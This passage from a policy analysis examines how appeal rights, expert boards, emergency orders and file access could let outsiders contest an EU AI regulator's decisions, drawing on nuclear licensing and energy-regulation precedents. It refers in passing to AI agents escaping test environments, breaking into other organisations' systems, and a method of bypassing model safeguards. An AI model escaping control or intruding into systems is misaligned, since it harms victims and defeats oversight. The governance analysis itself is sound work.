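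A rival's motives matter less when the dispute is only about what the law means, but there may still be nobody in court to speak for the people at risk. In *Burgess v Office of Fair Trading* (2005), the Consumers' Association, the organisation behind Which?, joined a funeral director's appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal. A safety group could similarly join a case that a rival developer had started and largely paid for, and object if the two companies tried to settle on terms that suited only them.

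## Appeal rules that an AI safety regulator would need

Companies mostly contest a regulator's decisions when those decisions cost them money, so legislators who want someone to represent the people at risk have to provide for it in the appeal rules. They have seven choices to make, and being generous on one can be worthless without the others. For example, a hospital gains little from a right to appeal the regulator's decision to close a case if it can't see the file.

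| Choice | Options, from narrow to wide | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Fines and orders; also closures and commitments; also refusals and silence | Refusals are the most numerous and leave the least evidence |
| Who may appeal | The developer; also victims and users; also designated groups or a public advocate; anyone | More challengers find more mistakes and take up more staff time |
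| Grounds | Legal errors; also ignored evidence and sham reasons; also the choice of priorities | Wide grounds let judges run the regulator |
| Reviewer | An ordinary court; an expert board, then a court | A board understands the technology but needs experts without ties to developers |
| Speed | No deadline; fixed deadlines; a separate track for emergencies | Short deadlines favour whoever already has the evidence |
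| Cost | Each side pays its own; a cap on what losers pay; a levy on developers | Cheap appeals help poor plaintiffs and weak cases |
| Remedy | Better reasons; a fresh decision; the reviewer's own decision | A reviewer that decides the case itself saves years but takes over the regulator's job |

### Refusals, closures and commitments

Outsiders can't contest inaction without a document to challenge. A law can create one by treating silence as a refusal after a fixed period. The AI Office must already answer national authorities' requests about AI systems within four months, and the same limit could apply to complaints about models.

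Giving every complainant full reasons would take a lot of staff time. Suppose the Office receives 400 complaints about models in a year. If a one-page reply takes half a day, answering them all would occupy about one official. If a formal decision takes ten days, issuing one for every complaint would occupy 18, nearly half of the 40 or so people who work on AI safety. It would be better to send everyone the short reply and reserve formal decisions for complainants who can appeal.

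The Office could still answer that it is too busy, which a court can't easily check. But the Office could publish how many serious complaints it dropped for lack of staff, so that the politicians who set its budget would see the number. Reviewers could also rule on any point of law in a refusal, even if the Office gave a second reason. If the Office declined to investigate the summer 2026 break-ins both because the AI Act exempts testing and because it lacked staff, a board could rule on the exemption without ordering an investigation.

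The best time to contest commitments is before they become binding. In competition cases, the European Commission publishes a summary of them and gives outsiders at least a month to comment. Its procedural regulation for AI models has no such step, and adding one would take little effort.

For the appeal, the Office could list its concerns and explain which promise meets each one. If it was worried about a leaky test environment and poor monitoring, but the promises covered only the leak, an outsider could point out that nothing addressed the monitoring. The reviewer wouldn't have to decide how strict the promises should be.

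### What nuclear licensing shows

The nearest precedent in safety regulation is American nuclear licensing. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must hold a hearing on a licence if anyone "whose interest may be affected" asks for one. In reactor cases it generally presumes that people living within about 50 miles have such an interest, so they don't need to prove that an accident is likely.

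Outsiders then face a harder test. They must file *contentions*, which are specific objections that they can support with facts or expert opinion. A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, decides which contentions deserve a hearing. When the company Holtec planned to store used nuclear fuel in New Mexico, several environmental groups and an oil and gas company filed many contentions. The board rejected them all, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in *Beyond Nuclear v NRC* (2024). In a 2025 case about a similar site in Texas, the Supreme Court held that only parties to the NRC's proceeding may challenge the licence in court, so outsiders whom the board turns away can contest only their exclusion.

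Nobody seems to have counted how often hearings change a nuclear licence, but refusals are very rare. By the early 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had never refused a licence for a power plant. In January 1984 a board refused one for the Byron plant in Illinois because of doubts about the quality of construction, but approved it that October after hearing more evidence. In 1997 another board rejected a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana, partly because the NRC's staff hadn't properly examined whether racial bias had influenced the choice of site. The company withdrew its application the next year.

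Hearings also give outsiders bargaining power. New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper opposed new licences for the Indian Point plant near New York City for about ten years. In 2017 its owner agreed to close it by 2021 if they dropped their objections. Gas plants then replaced much of the plant's electricity, so it isn't clear that the public gained.

Opponents of hearings blame them for delay, but other factors also slowed nuclear reactor projects. In a memorandum to its commissioners, the NRC (2013) cites research showing that the average time for a reactor to get through licensing and start commercial operation rose from five years and nine months for those that entered the process in 1965 to seven years and one month for those that entered in 1968. A 1981 forecast put the time for 1970 applicants at more than 12 years. The memorandum calls hearings "undoubtedly one reason"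 for the increase. Regulators were also adding safety requirements in those years, and many utilities slowed construction because demand for electricity grew less than they had expected. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) describes hearings as one of several influences, and traces many of the longest steps to procedures that the NRC could change itself.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has now changed some of its hearing rules. Hearings used to wait until its staff had finished their technical review. *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the NRC's proposal from March, would start them as soon as practicable after a board accepted a contention. The proposal kept the boards because of their independence and expertise. The NRC expected the changes to save everyone involved $9 million to $10 million a year, which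 is probably more than the AI Office spends on its safety staff.

Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes the NRC's final rule, announced on 30 October. Most cases should take about a year, and each hearing notice has to give a completion date. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the proposal barely changed the tests for standing and contentions, so the NRC mainly chose to make outsiders move faster. That seems a better answer to delay than excluding them. But the law firm Orrick complained in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that some long disputes had little to do with safety, and a faster timetable doesn't fix that.

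An AI regulator could copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) demand for specific, supported objections. Someone who alleges that a developer's test environment leaks would have to produce evidence, such as an incident report or a researcher's findings, but wouldn't have to prove that another leak will hurt them. The nuclear rules would suit the testing that Newsom has proposed for California, if a model needed to pass before release. They are less useful against the AI Office, which supervises models already on sale. Anyone can ask the NRC to act against a plant already running, but a refusal doesn't lead to a hearing, and courts generally won't review it.

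The Atomic Energy Act requires hearings on some licences even if nobody objects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relaxed its rules for these hearings in 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) reports that the hearings no longer require specific environmental findings. An AI law could similarly require a reviewer to check every commitments decision about systemic risk, because nobody has a motive to contest these decisions. There would probably be only a few of them a year.

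### An expert appeal board

If judges defer to the regulator on every technical question, outsiders will lose even when they are right. Several EU agencies therefore have boards of appeal that include specialists. The board at ACER, the agency that coordinates Europe's national energy regulators, can fully re-examine ACER's technical judgments, while the EU's General Court checks them only to a limited extent. The board has four months to decide, and an appeal doesn't suspend ACER's decision unless the board orders it. If the board finds a mistake, it sends the case back to ACER, which has to follow the board's ruling.

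Two judgments from 25 June 2025 show who can't appeal to the board. Both concerned the price of balancing energy, which grid operators buy at short notice to match supply with demand (Burelli 2026, *Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market*). In 2022 ACER capped that price at €15,000 per megawatt-hour for four years, down from a technical limit of about €99,999. ACER addressed the decision to grid operators, but the cap threatened the earnings of suppliers such as RWE and Uniper, which had opposed it in a consultation.

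The board refused to hear the two companies, and the General Court agreed. ACER's founding regulation uses the Treaty's test of direct and individual concern, and the cap affected every present and future supplier. The court also held that the cap was a general rule, so the companies could have gone straight to the court without showing individual concern, but by then the two-month deadline had long passed. Burelli objects that companies that aren't sure how a court will classify a decision have to file with both the board and the court.

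The General Court reasoned that a lighter review is enough for people with a more distant legal connection to a decision. Applying that reasoning to AI would give the developer an expert board and the people at risk an ordinary court. Burelli suggests that the kind of review should depend on how technically difficult the decision is, which makes more sense for AI safety. An AI board would need its own list of who may appeal and a duty to pass misdirected cases to the right court.

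It would also need a different legal basis, because the Treaty lets legislators set special conditions for appeals against EU agencies, but the AI Office is part of the Commission. Legislators could make the Office a separate agency, which might also keep it further from trade policy. Or they could copy the internal review that environmental groups use, which lets a group go to court after the Commission replies to its request. An independent panel could examine each request before the Commission replies.

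Finding members for an appeal board may be difficult, because many people who understand the most capable models work for their developers. When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in the previous 12 months. The same test could apply to board members, though anyone who had advised the AI Office on a case would have to stand aside.

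### Emergency orders

Four months is far too long if a model is breaking into hospital computer systems. The Commission can order interim measures without waiting for an appeal. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman saying in September that it can recall models "in extreme cases". But the procedural regulation doesn't specify how long interim measures may last or when the Commission must confirm them.

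The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows why these rules matter. Perez reports that the government neither published the order nor stated its legal basis. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair process set out in law. The government restored access in stages, and the models returned worldwide after Anthropic trained a filter against a method of bypassing their safeguards. Of the 40 AI governance instruments Perez examined, only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully covered when it may start again.

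A better procedure would let the regulator act immediately and put the review afterwards:

- The order takes effect at once, and the regulator gives written reasons within three days.
- The appeal board hears the developer within ten days.
- The order lapses after 30 days unless the regulator confirms it, after also hearing customers and people at risk.

A mistaken order against a model that earns €100 million a month would cost the developer about €33 million if the board lifted it after ten days, and €1.8 billion if the developer had to wait 18 months for a court. The quick review therefore also helps people who want a bold regulator, because it makes mistakes much cheaper.

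Outsiders also need a way to ask for an emergency order. In about 80% of the 1,213 AI incidents that Perez analyzed, nobody stopped the system. A designated safety body could have the right to a yes-or-no answer to its request within 72 hours. Delay in lifting an order hurts the model's users, so outsiders could have a week to comment, and the model would return unless they convinced the board that the danger remained.

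### Letting outsiders see secret files

The AI Office's file on an escaped agent may describe flaws that attackers could use. The procedural regulation already lets a developer's outside lawyers and technical experts see such files mostly unredacted. Under Article 8, the developer must give the Commission their names in advance. They may have to read the documents on the Commission's premises, and they can't tell the developer what they read. If they go to work for the developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the following three years, they must inform the Commission.

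Legislators could extend this method to outsiders, with some changes:

- **Timing:** Access would begin when the Office proposed commitments or closed a case, since there may be no preliminary findings.
- **Dangerous details:** The Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would harm the company that supplied it more than it would help the defence. For outsiders, it should also consider the danger to the public.
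- **Penalties:** The regulation makes the lawyers and experts follow the terms of access but sets no penalty for breaking them. Fines and a ban from later cases would help.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has procedures for giving sensitive information to people who aren't yet parties to a case, if they can show that they need it and will probably have standing.

If a hospital's lawyer read in the file that a developer's promises leave a serious gap, the lawyer still couldn't tell the hospital why it should spend €200,000 on an appeal. A public advocate with its own cleared staff would avoid this problem, since the people who read the file could also decide whether to appeal.

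Using an advocate would also limit the number of readers. If each reader has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking something, the chance of a leak is about 2% with ten readers and 18% with a hundred. The board could withhold the most dangerous details from the advocate but answer written questions about them.

Secrecy would do less damage if the public knew that a case existed. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's escaped models from a company blog post. Victims and groups would know when to ask questions if there were a public list of serious incidents, with the technical details removed.

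### Costs and remedies

Congress has long barred the NRC from paying outsiders' costs in its hearings. California's utility regulator, by contrast, makes utilities pay the reasonable costs of customer groups that contributed substantially to a decision, even if the regulator didn't accept everything they asked for. This rewards useful evidence, so it should suit AI cases better than a rule that pays only winners. The money could come from a levy on developers. If they earned €50 billion a year in the EU between them, a levy of 0.01% would raise €5 million, enough for a small advocate's office and several appeals.

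The appeal board should usually order the regulator to decide again, with reasons and by a deadline. This leaves priorities to the regulator, but the process can take years, as it did with Freeserve's complaint about BT. If the regulator made the same mistake twice, the board could itself find that the developer had broken the law. The regulator would still decide the penalty, so outsiders would have no right to have anyone fined.

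Mistakes about the law need a remedy that extends beyond the individual case. Abiri recommends remedies that correct the rule as well as the outcome. If a board found that the AI Office had read the testing exemption too broadly, the Office would have to review the other cases it had closed based on that reading.

### Trimming developers' rights instead

Legislators could also reduce the imbalance by making developers' appeals less burdensome. In the earlier model of an official deciding whether to fine a developer, halving the burden of an appeal lowers the certainty she needs from 68% to 59%. Letting outsiders contest half of all closed cases lowers it to 58%. But making appeals less burdensome also reduces the regulator's workload, which outsiders' appeals would increase.

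One way to trim appeals is for courts to defer more to the regulator. European human rights law limits this for large fines, which need a court with full powers of review. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that federal courts must interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency. Deference could therefore grow mainly on technical questions, such as whether a safeguard works. More deference would also make lenient decisions harder to overturn, because courts would defer to the regulator when an outsider disputes its view of a safeguard.

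Shorter deadlines are less risky. The Commission already sets a 50-page limit, not counting evidence in annexes, on a developer's answer to preliminary findings. But a start-up can't put 30 lawyers on a case as a large company can, so small developers should be able to get extensions.

The safest change is to stop suspending fines automatically during appeals, a practice that explains much of Ireland's trouble in collecting data protection fines. A developer could pay the fine into a blocked account and get the money back with interest if it won. This would stop guilty developers from appealing just to postpone payment, and innocent ones would lose little.

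Limiting developers' appeals helps if officials fear being appealed or have too much work. But it does nothing if officials are too close to developers or misread the law in a developer's favour, because nobody in court would have a reason to point that out. Legislators could first end the automatic suspension of decisions under appeal and tighten deadlines, since both are easy, and then let outsiders contest legal errors and inadequate commitments.

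### The summer 2026 case under three sets of rules

Suppose the AI Office opens proceedings against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and closes them on 1 June 2027 without a fine. OpenAI has made binding promises to have outside auditors check its test environments and to warn future victims within three days. No downstream provider has complained.

The table compares three appeal rules. The first lets only the developer appeal, the second adds harmed people, and the third also adds a public advocate. Under the assumed deadlines, developers and harmed people have two months to appeal, the advocate has one month because it has already seen the file, and a board decides within four months.

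| Rules | Who could act | By when | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm only | OpenAI | 1 August 2027 | No appeal, because OpenAI offered the promises; they stand |
| Harmed persons added | Also the organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into | Appeal by 1 August; ruling by 1 December | Perhaps an order to reconsider how OpenAI treats past victims |
| Public advocate added | Also the advocate, which comments on the draft promises in April | Appeal by 1 July; ruling by 1 November | Better promises before June, or an order to reconsider any gaps |

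Under the existing Treaty, a national government could also sue in the first case, by about 1 August. Anyone else would have few options. If OpenAI broke its promises, the Commission could reopen the case but wouldn't have to.

In the second case, Hugging Face would probably not appeal, since it is working with OpenAI. A smaller victim might, if it still didn't know what the agents had copied. It could argue that the promises protect only future victims. But OpenAI could send it the information in September, and the victim would drop its appeal. That would solve the victim's problem but wouldn't help the others. The board could keep the appeal going by letting another victim take it over. Even then, a victim would have little reason to spend money challenging the quality of OpenAI's auditors.

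The advocate's experts could read the file in April and object that OpenAI would choose its own auditors, or that nobody would monitor agents during a test. The Office could fix these problems before June, so the advocate might never need to appeal. If the Office ignored the second objection without giving a reason, the board would probably send the decision back.

An appeal could also leave the public worse off, because OpenAI made its promises voluntarily. Suppose the promises give 80% of the protection that ideal ones would. A successful appeal has a 50% chance of raising this to 100%, but it could also lead OpenAI to withdraw its promises and fight the case for years, leaving no protection in the meantime. The appeal is worth bringing only if the chance of withdrawal is below 12.5%. The Office could reduce this risk by requiring developers who settle to agree that their promises stay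 binding until it has decided again.

These rules might not resolve whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, because the Office can accept commitments without finding a breach. Avoiding a ruling on that question might be one of OpenAI's main reasons to settle. To get a ruling, the advocate would need a separate right to ask the board what the law means.

### What each side would accept

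Supporters of the three positions disagree less about procedure than about who should be able to appeal. The table gives their probable answers.

| Rule | Firm only | Harmed persons | Groups or public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast review of emergency orders | Yes | Yes, if they can speak before the regulator lifts one | Yes, on the same condition |
| No automatic suspension of fines | Yes, with a refund and interest | Yes | Yes |
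| Short published reasons for closing a case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board rulings on legal errors in refusals | Some would | Yes | Yes |
| Victims may contest commitments | Mostly no | Yes | Yes, but they would want more |
| Advocate sees the file and may appeal | No, though some would let it comment | Yes, if victims keep their own right | Yes |
| Board decides the case after a repeated mistake | No | Yes | Yes |

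The first column covers a range of views. Scalia would have let a company sue if an escaped agent had harmed it more than it harmed everyone else, so he might have accepted victims' appeals in principle. He would surely have rejected an appeal by an advocate who had suffered no harm. Industry groups might accept an advocate's comments on draft commitments more readily than a right of appeal, because comments wouldn't make a developer wait months to learn whether its settlement would stand.

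Supporters of victims' rights and of a public advocate could also disagree. If an advocate thought a quick settlement was best for the public, a victim might still want a finding of breach to use in its own lawsuit for damages. Letting both appeal and having the board hear their cases together would add only a few weeks. But the AI Act's existing institutions would need work first. National authorities are the closest thing the Act has to official challengers, and Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.
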